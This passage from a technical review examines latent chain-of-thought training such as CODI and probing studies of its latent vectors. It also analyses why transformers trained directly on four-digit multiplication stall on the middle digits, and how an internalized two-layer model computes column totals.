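These models still take extra sequential steps, because the six vectors chain several passes together as written tokens do. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show what a model can compute in a single pass.

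CODI uses one set of weights as both teacher and student and adds up three losses:

L = α L_teacher + β L_student + γ L_KD.

The teacher loss trains the model to write the steps and the answer. The student loss trains it to answer after the six vectors. The last term compares the two modes at a single position, the colon in "The answer is:", across all M layers:

L_KD = (1/M) Σₗ |sg(hₗ_teacher) − hₗ_student|.

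The operator sg blocks gradients, so only the student's hidden state moves towards the teacher's.

Shen and colleagues justify the choice of one position with a short derivation. Without the softmax, an attention head's output is a sum of contributions from different tokens, so the written steps R add the term W_V R (W_K R)ᵀ q to the output at the colon. Here q is the query at that position, and W_V and W_K are the head's value and key matrices. Under this simplification, the steps affect the answer only by shifting one vector per layer, and the student can learn to produce the same shift by other means. Real attention includes the softmax, so the argument is only approximate.

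On GSM8K with GPT-2 Small, CODI scored 43.7%, compared with 44.1% for explicit CoT, 34.1% for Coconut and 19.1% for direct training. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model it scored 55.6%, compared with 61.6% for explicit CoT. GPT-2 took 0.062 seconds per problem with the six vectors, 0.17 seconds with written steps and 0.035 seconds when answering directly.

Without the comparison at the colon, accuracy fell to 24.5%, so the six extra passes do little by themselves. Shen and colleagues also leave the last written equation out of the training data, because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from it and its hidden state would reflect little else. When they kept that equation, accuracy fell to 31.7%.

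Some of the vectors can be read by applying the model's output layer to them. In one problem, this produced the intermediate results 20, 7 and 27, with vectors in between that seemed meaningless. Among correctly answered problems, the right number was among the top five candidates in 97.1% of cases when there was one intermediate result and 75.0% when there were three. A GPT-2 model that learned to write just these numbers as its steps scored only 34.0%, so the vectors probably contain more than the readable numbers.

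### Which intermediate values the model uses

Finding 20 in a vector doesn't establish that the answer depends on it. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested this on a task where every intermediate value is known. The inputs are numbers x₁, x₂, and so on, and the model computes

s₁ = x₁, sₜ = sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1 (mod 50).

With inputs 7, 12 and 9, for example, s₂ is 85, which leaves a remainder of 35, and s₃ is 316, which leaves a remainder of 16. This is a two-hop problem, and 35 is its only intermediate result. The main model was a three-layer CODI network with six vectors.

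On two-hop problems, linear probes decoded s₂ almost perfectly from all six vectors but could not decode the last input, x₃, from any of them. x₃ appeared at the position just before the answer, where several attention heads read it directly from the question. The model thus prepares s₂ in the vectors and combines it with x₃ only at the end.

Liang and Pan tested where s₂ affects the answer. They took pairs of problems with the same x₃ but different s₂, and replaced one hidden state in the first problem's run with its counterpart from the second. At the marker that precedes the vectors, the swap made the model give the second problem's answer in 90.1% of cases. The rate was 80.1% at the first vector, 71.5% at the second, 0.5% at the fifth and zero at the sixth. So s₂ is present in all six vectors, but changing it in the last two has almost no effect on the answer.

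The role of the middle vectors is less clear. When Liang and Pan corrupted x₂ and then restored the original hidden state at a single vector, the repair had no effect if that vector was the third or later. Yet when they blocked the answer position from reading any vector or marker except the third vector, the model kept 94% of its accuracy. The two results are compatible if the model stores several copies of s₂. The third copy would then be enough on its own, but repairing it would not help while the first two remained wrong.

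In three-hop problems, s₂ could usually be decoded from the early vectors and s₃ near the end marker, though in some runs only s₃ could be decoded. With four or more hops, only the last one or two intermediate values before the answer could be decoded, and this was still true at 31 hops. The pattern was much the same with one to twenty vectors and two to seven layers.

The arithmetic helps explain why this could work. Multiplying by x modulo m merges different values into one whenever x and m share a factor. For example, multiplying by 10 and adding 1 modulo 50 can only give 1, 11, 21, 31 or 41, so earlier inputs can affect the answer only by determining which of these five values results. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 merge values in this way, and a long sequence has on average less than one step after the last merge. The final inputs therefore determine much of the answer. With a prime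 modulus, no input merges values, so the answer depends on the whole sequence.

Liang and Pan compared moduli on sequences of up to 32 inputs.

| Modulus | Direct training | CODI | Explicit CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 5.4% | 8.7% | 100.0% |
| 47 (prime) | 2.1% | 8.3% | 90.9% |
| 46 = 2 × 23 | 5.9% | 16.7% | 93.6% |
| 49 = 7 × 7 | 8.5% | 20.0% | 100.0% |
| 50 = 2 × 5 × 5 | 25.8% | 44.0% | 100.0% |
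| 48 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 | 45.6% | 91.1% | 100.0% |

With prime moduli, even the last intermediate value was no longer decodable. Explicit CoT handled nine of the ten moduli tested but scored 28.7% at modulus 43. The table looks more like a gradual scale than the contrast between primes and composites that Liang and Pan describe. Modulus 46 is composite, but CODI did nearly as badly there as with a prime. About half of the inputs for that modulus merge values, but all except one of those merge them only in pairs.

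A second task, which doesn't use modular arithmetic, supports this reading. The model applied a sequence of functions from a fixed random library to one of 50 states, and Liang and Pan varied how many of the functions merged states. On five-hop problems, all the intermediate states were decodable when every function merged states, only the late ones were when some functions did, and none were when no function did. On problems with two to four hops, the model formed all the intermediate states even without merging, so the number of hops also matters.

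These results don't prove that the model skips the early steps, since it might represent them in a form that can't be decoded with the probes or the output layer. But restoring hidden states in the vectors helped more when a late input was corrupted than when an early one was, as we would expect if the early inputs mattered less.

A model can also form a step-by-step trace without extra passes. A directly trained three-layer network formed the intermediate values one after another, each at the position of the next input, while a five-layer network on the same task showed almost no such trace. In CODI, the trace depends on training the model to write the steps. It remained when Liang and Pan removed the comparison between teacher and student, but disappeared when they also removed the teacher's task of writing the steps.

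In larger models, the vectors may influence answers less than their contents suggest. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied models of up to 8 billion parameters whose vectors had no training target of their own. A linear map from the vectors recovered much of the hidden states of written steps, and Chang and colleagues call the vectors faithful encodings of the reasoning. But removing all the vectors changed only 10.7% of answers. Removing all but the first changed 8.7%, which is weak evidence for their claim that the early vectors are critical. Small edits to an early vector changed up to 24.1% of answers, which shows that the vectors can steer the output. Chang and colleagues aimed these edits at the correct answer, though, so they don't show how much the vectors normally steer it. Transplanting the vectors from another problem changed 2.5%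 of answers, whereas transplanting written steps changed 95.0%.

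## What each digit of a product requires, and why ordinary training stalls

Direct training fails almost completely on long multiplication, even when the same network can master it through stepwise internalization. The arithmetic is simple enough that we can work out exactly what each digit of the product requires, which helps locate where direct training gets stuck.

### Columns, carries and column totals

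Write the two factors as a₃a₂a₁a₀ and b₃b₂b₁b₀ and the product as c₇…c₀, with index 0 for the units. The partial product aᵢbⱼ counts units of 10^(i+j), so it belongs to column i + j. The column sum is

sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ over all i + j = k.

Each column also receives a carry from the one below. Starting from r₋₁ = 0, Bai and colleagues define the column total ĉₖ and derive both the digit and the next carry from it:

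ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁, cₖ = ĉₖ mod 10, rₖ = ⌊ĉₖ / 10⌋.

The column total therefore contains everything from the columns below that is required to compute the higher columns. A procedure that has ĉ₃ can discard columns 0 to 3 and still finish the product correctly.

An example from Bai and colleagues' data is 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965.

| Column | Partial products | Column sum | Carry in | Column total | Digit | Carry out |
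|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1×5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 3×5 + 1×1 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 3×5 + 3×1 + 1×0 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 8×5 + 3×1 + 3×0 + 1×5 | 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 8×1 + 3×0 + 3×5 | 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 8×0 + 3×5 | 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| 6 | 8×5 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Substituting each carry into the next column gives a formula without any carries:

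ĉₖ = ⌊sₖ + sₖ₋₁/10 + sₖ₋₂/100 + … + s₀/10ᵏ⌋.

For column 3 this is 48 + 1.8 + 0.16 + 0.005 = 49.965, which rounds down to 49. The formula includes every partial product with i + j ≤ k, so c₀ depends on one product, c₁ on three, c₂ on six, c₃ on ten, c₄ on thirteen, c₅ on fifteen, and c₆ and c₇ on all sixteen. A network could therefore compute the weighted sum in parallel and round down at the end, instead of passing carries along one column at a time.

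Each lower column counts for a tenth as much as the one above it, but it can still decide a higher digit. Changing 8331 to 8332 makes the product 41,784,980 and raises c₄ from 7 to 8. The changed digit has no partial product in column 4, so s₄ is still 23, but the carry into that column grows from 4 to 5. The carry is at most 1 when adding two numbers, whereas it reaches 35 in 9999 × 9999.

If the model writes the lowest digit first, the digits already written help somewhat. c₃ = 9 shows that the total of column 3 ends in 9, but not that 4 carries over. A model that can also estimate the total to within less than 5 has enough information to identify the total as 49 and the carry as 4.

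### Most digits right, almost every product wrong

Bai and colleagues trained a network with two layers and four attention heads from scratch on 80,800 four-digit multiplication problems. The training data contained only questions and answers, with the lowest digits written first. Progress stopped after 13 epochs, when the model got about 1% of the products and about 81% of the individual digits right, and training for 60 epochs did not change that. A version with twelve layers and eight heads got the same 1% of products and 80% of digits right.

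The two percentages are consistent, since 19% wrong digits is about one and a half per product, enough to make nearly all the products wrong. Accuracy on the training problems was also about 1%, so the model never fitted its examples, and the failure can't be explained by memorising them and failing on new ones. The network was large enough, because the same two-layer design solves the task after stepwise internalization.

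To see where training stalled, Bai and colleagues recorded the loss for each answer digit and the norm of that loss's gradient, which measures how strongly the digit influences the weight updates. The losses for c₀ and c₁, followed by c₇, fell to near zero almost immediately, and their gradients then shrank. The model learned c₂ later. The losses for c₃ to c₆ levelled off and stayed there, even though these digits were by then the only remaining source of gradients. The twelve-layer model showed a similar pattern.

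The early success on c₇ is possible, even though that digit depends on all sixteen partial products, because a rough estimate of the product's size is usually enough to predict it. In the example, the leading digits 83 and 50 put the product between 41.5 and 42.84 million, so it begins with 4. The same estimate leaves c₆ undecided between 1 and 2.

### What the learning curves prove

Bai and colleagues conclude that direct training gets stuck in a local optimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves, although a much better one exists. They argue that a model stuck there lacks the long-range dependencies that the middle digits need. Their evidence comes from the perturbation test and the probes described earlier. In the directly trained model, changes to the earlier input digits do not affect the middle output digits as they should, and probes read the column total much less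 accurately than in the internalized model.

The curves show that only certain digits fail and that the solved digits are no longer competing for gradients, but they don't prove that training has reached a local optimum in the strict sense. A long plateau that training would eventually cross would look the same. The persistent gradients don't distinguish the two cases either, because the gradient from a single batch can be large even when the average over all batches is close to zero.

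More training might therefore have helped, but a later experiment makes this less likely. Sixty epochs amount to about 4.8 million training examples, counting repeats. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer network on a million distinct problems for 200,000 updates of 128 problems each, or 25.6 million examples counting repeats. The middle digits still did not converge, and accuracy was again 1%. Their model wrote the highest digit first, so the stall is not limited to one writing order. However, this was a single run, and the same network learned the task once spaces separated the digits.

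The missing dependencies might be a symptom of the failure rather than its cause, because a model that cannot predict c₄ will respond poorly to the inputs that determine c₄, whatever prevented it from learning. Changing the training gives better evidence. With an extra loss that teaches the column totals, the two-layer network succeeds.

### Whether transformers "can't" learn multiplication directly

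The claim in the title of Bai and colleagues' paper that transformers can't learn multiplication is too strong if taken literally. Deng and colleagues reached 29% on four-digit products by directly training the pretrained GPT-2 Small, with ten times as many problems. They also list results for MathGLM, the model from Yang, Ding and colleagues' *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator* (2023): 80% with 100 million parameters, 90% with 500 million and 95% with 2 billion. Bai and colleagues cite the 95% as a plateau, which it may be, but a model with that accuracy has learned most of what the middle digits require.

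A small network can do even better. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) trained a randomly initialised network the size of GPT-2 Small on 300,000 multiplication problems with factors of one to five digits. They compared four ways of writing these problems.

| Format | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.08 | 0.01 |
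| Product written lowest digit first | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Zeros added so that all numbers have equal length | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Both changes | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With both changes and training on up to 15 digits, the network was nearly perfect up to 12 × 12 and reached 0.84 on 15 × 15. It wrote no intermediate steps at any stage.

Bai and colleagues' format already had the lowest digit first and factors of equal length, but it lacked easier problems. *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment suggesting that easier problems help a great deal. On five-digit products, a one-layer network scored 0%. Adding layers raised accuracy to 1.6%, and also reversing the answer digits raised it to 8.7%. Accuracy rose to 99.9% when the training data also contained more problems whose multiplier had at most one nonzero digit. In such a problem each column contains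 a single partial product, so the network can learn products and carries before it has to add several products together.

*Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024) also tested mixed lengths. A small GPT model trained on two-, three- and four-digit problems together got 80.5% of four-digit products right. These results don't isolate the effect of easy problems in the two-layer network, because the successful models were also deeper or trained on more data.

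In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, the later version of their work, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute 99.9% accuracy to added layers and reversed digits, without mentioning easy problems. In the 2024 version, that combination gave 8.7%. The 99.9% matches the earlier result for a twelve-layer network trained with easy problems included, so the later training probably included them too.

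Direct training therefore tends to stall on the middle digits when it uses only full-length problems in a compact format, and adding layers does not reliably help. The title is too broad, because direct training can succeed under other conditions.

### Adding products is the hard part

Qiu and colleagues (2024) also showed which feature of the middle digits makes them difficult. They measured a one-layer network's accuracy on each digit of the product when it multiplied a five-digit number by different kinds of multiplier. In the table, d stands for a digit that varies, and the figures are percentages.

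| Answer digit | Multiplier 0000d | Multiplier d000d | Multiplier ddddd |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₉ | 100 | 98.6 | 91.3 |
| c₈ | 100 | 96.9 | 39.9 |
| c₇ | 100 | 95.2 | 13.4 |
| c₆ | 100 | 85.1 | 10.5 |
| c₅ | 98.4 | 40.2 | 9.9 |
| c₄ | 95.4 | 28.6 | 9.5 |
| c₃ | 94.4 | 96.0 | 10.5 |
| c₂ | 94.9 | 96.4 | 12.3 |
| c₁ | 99.6 | 99.5 | 32.6 |
| c₀ | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The results for d000d are the most informative. Long multiplication by a number such as 70003 produces two rows that overlap only in columns 4 and 5. Accuracy collapses in those columns and drops less in column 6, which receives their carry. Writing the answer lowest digit first still left columns 4 and 5 at 34.4% and 42.5%. With five varying digits, accuracy in most of the middle columns is 10%, the same as random guessing. The network trained on only 128,000 problems, so longer training might have improved these numbers, but the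 location of the errors suggests that the obstacle is adding products, more than carries alone.

Carries vary in difficulty. For a five-digit number times a single digit, Qiu and colleagues sorted the training data by what each column requires. The loss fell first for products that produce no carry, then for products that produce one and for the carry itself. The network next learned to add an incoming carry, and finally to handle columns that both receive a carry and pass one on, where the loss was also noisiest. Problems with carries through several columns in a row, such as 47134 × 9 = 424206, remained hard.

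### Why the ends come before the middle

Much larger models show the same pattern on full products. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on up to 64,800 multiplication problems with three to five digits. Accuracy was above 95% for digits at both ends of the answer but fell to about 10% in the middle for the longer numbers.

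To explain this, they set some input digits to zero, multiply what is left, and count how often a given digit of the product is still correct. The units digits of the two inputs always determine the units digit of the product. A few leading input digits are usually enough to get the highest digit right, but a middle digit requires many input digits to calculate reliably. Because these results match the pattern they set out to explain, they conclude that language models learn a growing set of shortcuts rather than the multiplication algorithm.

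The explanation of the U shape is convincing, but the evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion, because models that eventually solve the task also learn the outer digits first. In Satariyan and colleagues' successful runs, the models learned c₀ and c₇ first, then c₁ and c₆, then c₂ and c₅, and finally c₃ and c₄. A model that will learn a working algorithm can therefore pass through the same U-shaped stage as one that will only ever learn shortcuts.

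*Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026) intervenes in the order in which networks learn the digits of a sum. Its six-layer networks added four numbers of up to three digits. They learned the thousands digit of the sum first and the units digit last, regardless of which end of the answer they wrote first. Zhao and colleagues attribute this order to mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps predict another. A single input digit helps predict the sum only if it is a hundreds digit, and then it helps predict only the thousands digit. The other relationships between input and output digits appear only when the carry into the next higher column is also known. For example, knowing the carry into the thousands column makes an input's hundreds digit useful for predicting the sum's hundreds digit.

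If so, preventing a model from learning the highest digit should also keep it from learning the rest. Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3, and most of the lower digits stayed close to random guessing even after hundreds of thousands of updates. Because random labels might have disturbed training in other ways, the researchers also tried keeping the correct answers and removing the thousands digit from the loss. The error rate on the three lower digits again stayed at about 90%. This is stronger evidence than a learning curve because it shows that learning one digit can depend on having learned another.

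Two-number addition seems to behave differently. Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that a one-layer network adding two five-digit numbers learned the units digit much faster than the others. The number of addends probably explains the disagreement. With two addends, the network can get the units digit by learning 100 combinations of digits. With four, a network that has found only three of the relevant units digits can still predict the units digit of the sum no better than chance.

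In multiplication by a single digit, the first and last digits of the product are easy to learn. An even digit in the units place of either factor makes the product's units digit even, and the leading digits indicate the product's rough size. Zhao and colleagues accordingly found that their networks learned such products from both ends inwards. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the middle digits of the product have neither advantage. To get c₃, the network must add four partial products and a carry and keep only the last digit, so finding one of the partial products barely improves the prediction. The parity task described earlier is hard for a similar reason. On this view, the middle digits are hard more because several inputs must be combined before any of them is useful than because those inputs are far away.

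### Errors in models without special training

The units digit is easy for a network trained on multiplication problems, but a general-purpose model trained on ordinary text may not have learned the rule for it. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) asked two versions of Llama 2 for 592 × 392, which is 232,064. Both confidently predicted the leading 2 but missed the final 4, although it requires only 2 × 2.

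Recent small models still struggle with moderately long products when they write no steps. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five open models on 16,991 problems of up to 3 × 4 digits. Qwen3.5-2B solved 56.4% overall but only 26.5% of the 3 × 3 problems, and Gemma-4-E2B solved 2.6% of those. At nearly every problem size, accuracy fell as more columns produced a carry.

Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were rarely far off. Its average relative error was 1.1%, and 64% of its wrong digits in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column were off by exactly one. An incorrect carry would produce such errors. A column total just below a multiple of ten, such as the 49.965 in the example, seems especially risky, because a small error there changes both the digit and the carry. Earlier work had found that errors in long addition were concentrated at such totals. Bolton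 and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two-digit multiplication and did not find it. The statistical model that described addition errors fitted the multiplication errors worse than a flat line did.

When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, its answer for that digit still had the correct parity in 92.7% of cases, compared with 44% expected by chance. Parity is easier to get right because it depends only on whether the last two digits of each factor are odd or even and on the carry from the units. But this pattern was weaker in the other two Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma, so it is not a general feature of how language models multiply.

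## How the internalized model multiplies four-digit numbers

Bai and colleagues chose a network of two layers with four attention heads each because it was the smallest that learned four-digit multiplication by stepwise internalization but failed to learn it by direct training. They trained it from scratch so that pretraining could not affect the comparison. In each epoch they removed eight more of the 46 tokens in the written steps, so none were left after about six epochs. The loss settled after thirteen epochs, so the network spent roughly half its training on questions and answers without written steps. It then solved all 1,000 test problems.

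Bai and colleagues report 80,800 training problems, exactly a tenth of the 808,000 in the original stepwise internalization experiments. They otherwise follow the same set-up, so they may have taken a subset or dropped a zero. The comparison holds either way, because both models trained on the same data. But if the larger figure is correct, the directly trained model saw 48 million examples, rather than 4.8 million, without learning the task.

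### Distant digits reach the answer

Changing the tens digit of 8331 from 3 to 4 increases its product with 5015 by 50,150, to 41,830,115. This changes every digit from c₁ to c₅. The units digit cannot change, and the two highest digits stay the same in this example.

When Bai and colleagues swapped digits of the factors one at a time, the internalized model's output scores changed where the arithmetic requires, unlike the failed model's. However, the model writes c₀ and c₁ before c₂, so both are part of its input when it produces c₂. Bai and colleagues do not specify whether they held these written digits fixed when they changed a factor. If they did not, some of the effect on c₂ may have come through c₁.

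Linear probes also predicted the column total more accurately from the internalized model. The probes covered digits c₂ to c₆ and used activations from the second layer, between its attention heads and its MLP block.

The failed model is a lenient yardstick here, because one can approximate a product of two digits fairly well without multiplying. For digits drawn evenly from 0 to 9, the best formula that only adds is

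ab ≈ 4.5a + 4.5b − 20.25,

and it accounts for 83% of the variance of ab. A probe could therefore score respectably on hidden states that held nothing but the input digits. In column 3, which has four partial products, its errors would have a standard deviation of about 16.5. A model that gets every digit right must have much better information than that somewhere. The probe adds a place and a form: a good deal of the column total is already there, along a single direction of the hidden state, before the last MLP block has run.

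### The attention tree for c₂

At any position from b₀ onward, each first-layer head attends to only two digits, one from each factor. The head adds what it retrieves to the hidden state at that position, where second-layer heads at later positions can read it. Bai and colleagues compare this to a cache, where a program keeps results that it will need again.

For example, the model predicts c₂, the hundreds digit, at the position of c₁, after it has written c₀ and c₁. From that position, two of the four second-layer heads attend, between them, to b₀, b₂, b₃, a separator, c₀ and c₁. For four of these positions, Bai and colleagues name the digits that the first layer had gathered. The values below are for 8331 × 5015, where a₃a₂a₁a₀ is 8331 and b₃b₂b₁b₀ is 5015.

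| Position that the second layer reads | Digits gathered there by the first layer | Their product | Column |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₀ | a₂ and b₀ | 3 × 5 = 15 | 2 |
| b₂ | a₁ and b₁ (head 1) | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 |
| b₂ | a₀ and b₂ (head 2) | 1 × 0 = 0 | 2 |
| b₃ | a₀ and b₁ | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 |
| c₀ | a₁ and b₀ (head 1) | 3 × 5 = 15 | 1 |
| c₀ | a₀ and b₁ (head 2) | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 |

Column 2 adds up to 15 + 3 + 0 = 18. Column 1 adds up to 15 + 1 = 16 and carries a 1 into column 2, so column 2 totals 19 and its digit is 9. The masking rule explains part of the layout. At b₀ the model has access to only one digit of the second factor, so it can pair a₂ with b₀ but can't pair a₁ with b₁ until a later position. The pair a₀ and b₁ appears twice, so the model may keep duplicates.

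Bai and colleagues find similar trees in the attention maps for the other output digits. Huang and colleagues' parity network, which was also trained by gradual deletion, has a broadly similar tree in which each position attends to exactly two others in every layer.

c₂ also depends on the product a₀b₀ (1 × 5 here), which has no clear place in the tree. Ignoring its carry would give the wrong hundreds digit in about 16% of problems. Bai and colleagues suggest that the model reuses a₀ and b₀ from the various positions that fetched them, or attends weakly to a₀ in the second layer.

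A third explanation, which seems at least as good, is that the model no longer needs a₀b₀ by this point. The carry out of column 0 is at most 8. If the model has the column sum of 16 and has already written c₁ = 6, the carry into column 1 must have been 0, because any other carry up to 8 would have produced a different digit. The model can therefore work out the carry from c₁ instead of a₀b₀, and c₁ is one of the positions that the second layer reads.

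### Answer digits as storage

The model writes its eight answer digits one at a time, so it can store results for later digits at the positions of earlier ones. The first layer gathers a₁b₀ and a₀b₁ at the position of c₀, where the model needs them to predict c₁. On the next pass, the second layer reads the same hidden state to compute the carry into column 2.

The model has only two layers, which strictly limits what it can carry over from one answer digit to the next. Second-layer heads can read the first layer's outputs at earlier positions, but there is no third layer to read the second layer's outputs. Suppose the second layer computes the column total 16 while the model predicts c₁. The model writes the 6, which later positions can read, but they cannot read the hidden state that contains the full total. To predict c₂, the model must therefore reconstruct the carry from first-layer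 outputs and the written digits.

This rules out the most literal form of internalized long multiplication, in which a hidden carry passes from column to column as the model produces each digit of the answer. The written solution also grouped its work differently, with one row for each digit of 5015. The tree for c₂ collects single-digit products from three of those rows but shows no sign of the complete rows. Bai and colleagues did not probe for the rows, so the model may contain some trace of them, but the attention maps fit a method that works by columns.

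### A head's output as a sum of two digit vectors

What a head writes when it attends to two digits follows almost directly from the definition of attention. Let A(a) be the vector that the head would pass on if it attended only to the digit a, and B(b) the same for b. If it gives a share α of its attention to the first and the rest to the second, its output is

α A(a) + (1 − α) B(b),

plus a small remainder. As a and b each run through the ten digits, this yields a hundred points. Mathematicians call such a set, made by adding every point of one set to every point of another, a Minkowski sum.

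The points form a nested pattern. If α is 0.8, fixing a at 3 puts the output near 0.8 A(3), and the ten values of b spread ten points around that spot. Each of the other nine values of a produces a similar cluster elsewhere, which makes ten clusters of ten points. Ignoring positional information, the same matrices turn both digits into vectors, so each cluster has the same shape as the arrangement of the ten cluster centers, at a quarter of the size. Bai and colleagues found this pattern when they projected the outputs of some heads into three dimensions.

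If α were exactly one half, the clusters would merge, and 3 and 5 would give the same vector as 5 and 3. This would be harmless in multiplication because both orders have the same product.

The nested clusters confirm that certain heads attend to two digits, but they are not in themselves a sign of multiplication. Attention forms weighted averages of vectors, so any head that attended to two digits would produce nested clusters, whatever the network did with them afterwards. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), which examines an image network called DINO, proves that the combined output of several attention heads always lies in a Minkowski sum, with one set for each head, whereas the sum in the multiplication model arises inside a single head.

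### From a sum to a product

Adding the vectors for two digits a and b does not multiply the digits. Any single number read linearly from the sum has the form f(a) + g(b), so its values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) must have the same total as its values at (0, 1) and (1, 0). For the product ab, those totals are 1 and 0. The additive formula given above is the best approximation of this form, and it gives 60.75 for 9 × 9 instead of 81.

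The model must therefore perform a nonlinear operation between the first layer's attention and the answer. The first layer's MLP block is the natural candidate. The hundred combinations mostly occupy separate points, so the block could in principle look up the product for each.

Leaving the multiplication until later would be awkward because information about which digits are paired could be lost. Suppose the first layer stored only the sum of each pair's digit vectors, and a second-layer head then added these sums with equal weights. The pairs (3, 5) and (2, 1) would give the same result as (3, 1) and (2, 5), although their products add up to 17 and 13 respectively. The model could avoid this confusion by marking each vector with its position or head, and leave all the multiplication to the last MLP block. However, probes can read the column total quite well before that block runs, which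 is evidence against this explanation.

The head could also form the products through its attention weights. The formula for the head's output treats α as fixed, but a real head computes its attention weights from the tokens it attends to. If the weight depends on one digit and the vector on the other, the output contains a product of the two. An attention map averaged over many problems would hide this, because averaging removes the variation in the weights. Bai and colleagues do not trace which of these mechanisms, if either, forms the products.

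*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) explains how a transformer multiplies modulo a prime, an easier case that suggests what a fuller explanation of four-digit multiplication could look like. Modulo 11, every number from 1 to 10 is a power of 2. For example, 3 is 2⁸ and 5 is 2⁴. Multiplying 3 by 5 means adding the exponents, which gives 2¹², or 4, the same as the remainder when 15 is divided by 11. The transformer learned to represent numbers by their exponents, so it could multiply by adding. The same mechanism appeared for ten primes from 59 to 113, and in about 80% of training runs for 113.

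The trick does not carry over directly to column sums, because they need the full product rather than a remainder and because zero is not a power of anything. But the researchers in that study saw the structure only after they reordered the numbers by exponent. Bai and colleagues use waves over the ordinary order of the digits, so they might miss a representation of products in the same way.

### Digits on a pentagonal prism

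Bai and colleagues took the final-layer hidden states at the point where the model predicts c₂ and projected them onto the three directions in which they vary most. In this projection, the ten possible digits sit at the corners of a pentagonal prism. The first direction separates even digits from odd ones, and each group forms a regular pentagon in the other two.

Two functions of the digit n produce this shape. One is parity, (−1)ⁿ, which is 1 for even digits and −1 for odd digits. The other maps n to the point (cos(2πn/5), sin(2πn/5)) on a circle. Each step from n to n + 1 turns this point by 72 degrees, so its position repeats every five digits.

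| Angle | Even digit | Odd digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 5 |
| 72° | 6 | 1 |
| 144° | 2 | 7 |
| 216° | 8 | 3 |
| 288° | 4 | 9 |

Each even digit is across the prism from the odd digit that differs from it by 5. The even digits go around their pentagon in the order 0, 6, 2, 8, 4, so each step in the reverse direction adds 4 and drops any tens.

The arrangement suits the decimal system because a number's remainders after division by 2 and by 5 together determine its last digit. The column total of 19 from the example is odd, and 19 steps of 72 degrees end at 288 degrees, which together identify the corner for 9. Adding ten changes neither the parity nor the angle, so a network that could compute both from a column total would not need to divide by ten to find the digit. Bai and colleagues show how the finished digits are arranged, but not how the network gets from a total to a corner of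 the prism.

Bai and colleagues contrast the prism with the failed model's hidden states at the same point, which have no obvious pattern. But the failed model does eventually learn c₂, the hundreds digit, so a network can apparently get that digit right without a visible prism. The prism may be part of what lets the successful model compute the harder digits, or it may be a by-product of better training.

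Successful networks can also arrange digits in other shapes. Satariyan and colleagues' six-layer network learned four-digit multiplication without any written steps, and its input embeddings of the digits lie in numerical order around a single circle.

### What the Fourier fits are worth

To quantify the pattern, Bai and colleagues describe parts of the network by ten values each, one for every digit, and measure how well six terms reproduce those values. The terms are a constant, a cosine and sine that repeat every ten digits, a cosine and sine that repeat every five, and parity. R² is the share of the variation around the mean that the fit captures. The first three rows of the table give their median R² values, and the last two give reference values that follow from the mathematics.

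| What the ten values describe | R² with six terms | R² with all ten terms |
|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 0.84 | 1 |
| Output weights of the last MLP block | 0.95 | 1 |
| Final hidden states | 0.99 | 1 |
| Random numbers (average) | 0.56 | 1 |
| The digits themselves: 0, 1, 2, …, 9 | 0.84 | 1 |

The last column carries no information. Ten independent terms reproduce any ten numbers exactly, so the perfect fit that Bai and colleagues report for the full basis was certain in advance. (They count eight dimensions in that basis, but there are ten.)

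Six terms can fit much of the variation by chance. Once the mean is removed, ten random numbers vary in nine dimensions, and the basis covers five of them, so the expected fit is 5/9, or about 0.56. The embeddings score well above that, at 0.84, but this is little evidence of waves, because an embedding that recorded only the size of each digit, as a straight line rising one unit per digit, would also score 0.84.

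The fit for the final hidden states is much better evidence. Bai and colleagues multiply each hidden state by the embeddings to get its ten values. In a network that uses one matrix for both input and output, as GPT-2 does, these values are the scores for the ten possible next digits. A model that gave one digit a high score and the other nine the same low score would reach a fit of only 0.56. To reach 0.99, the scores must follow a few smooth waves across the digits. Bai and colleagues publish no such fits for the failed model, so we can't tell whether the waves are specific to models that learn to multiply or common to networks that handle digits.

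### How the carry might work

The attention tree brings together the products that a carry depends on, but neither the tree nor the probes show how the model computes the carry from them. For column 2 in the example, adding the column sums with shrinking weights gives 18 + 1.6 + 0.05 = 19.65, while the true column total is 19. After a constant correction for the average fraction, such an unrounded sum is off by only about a quarter on average. A probe for the column total would therefore succeed even if the model never computed an exact carry.

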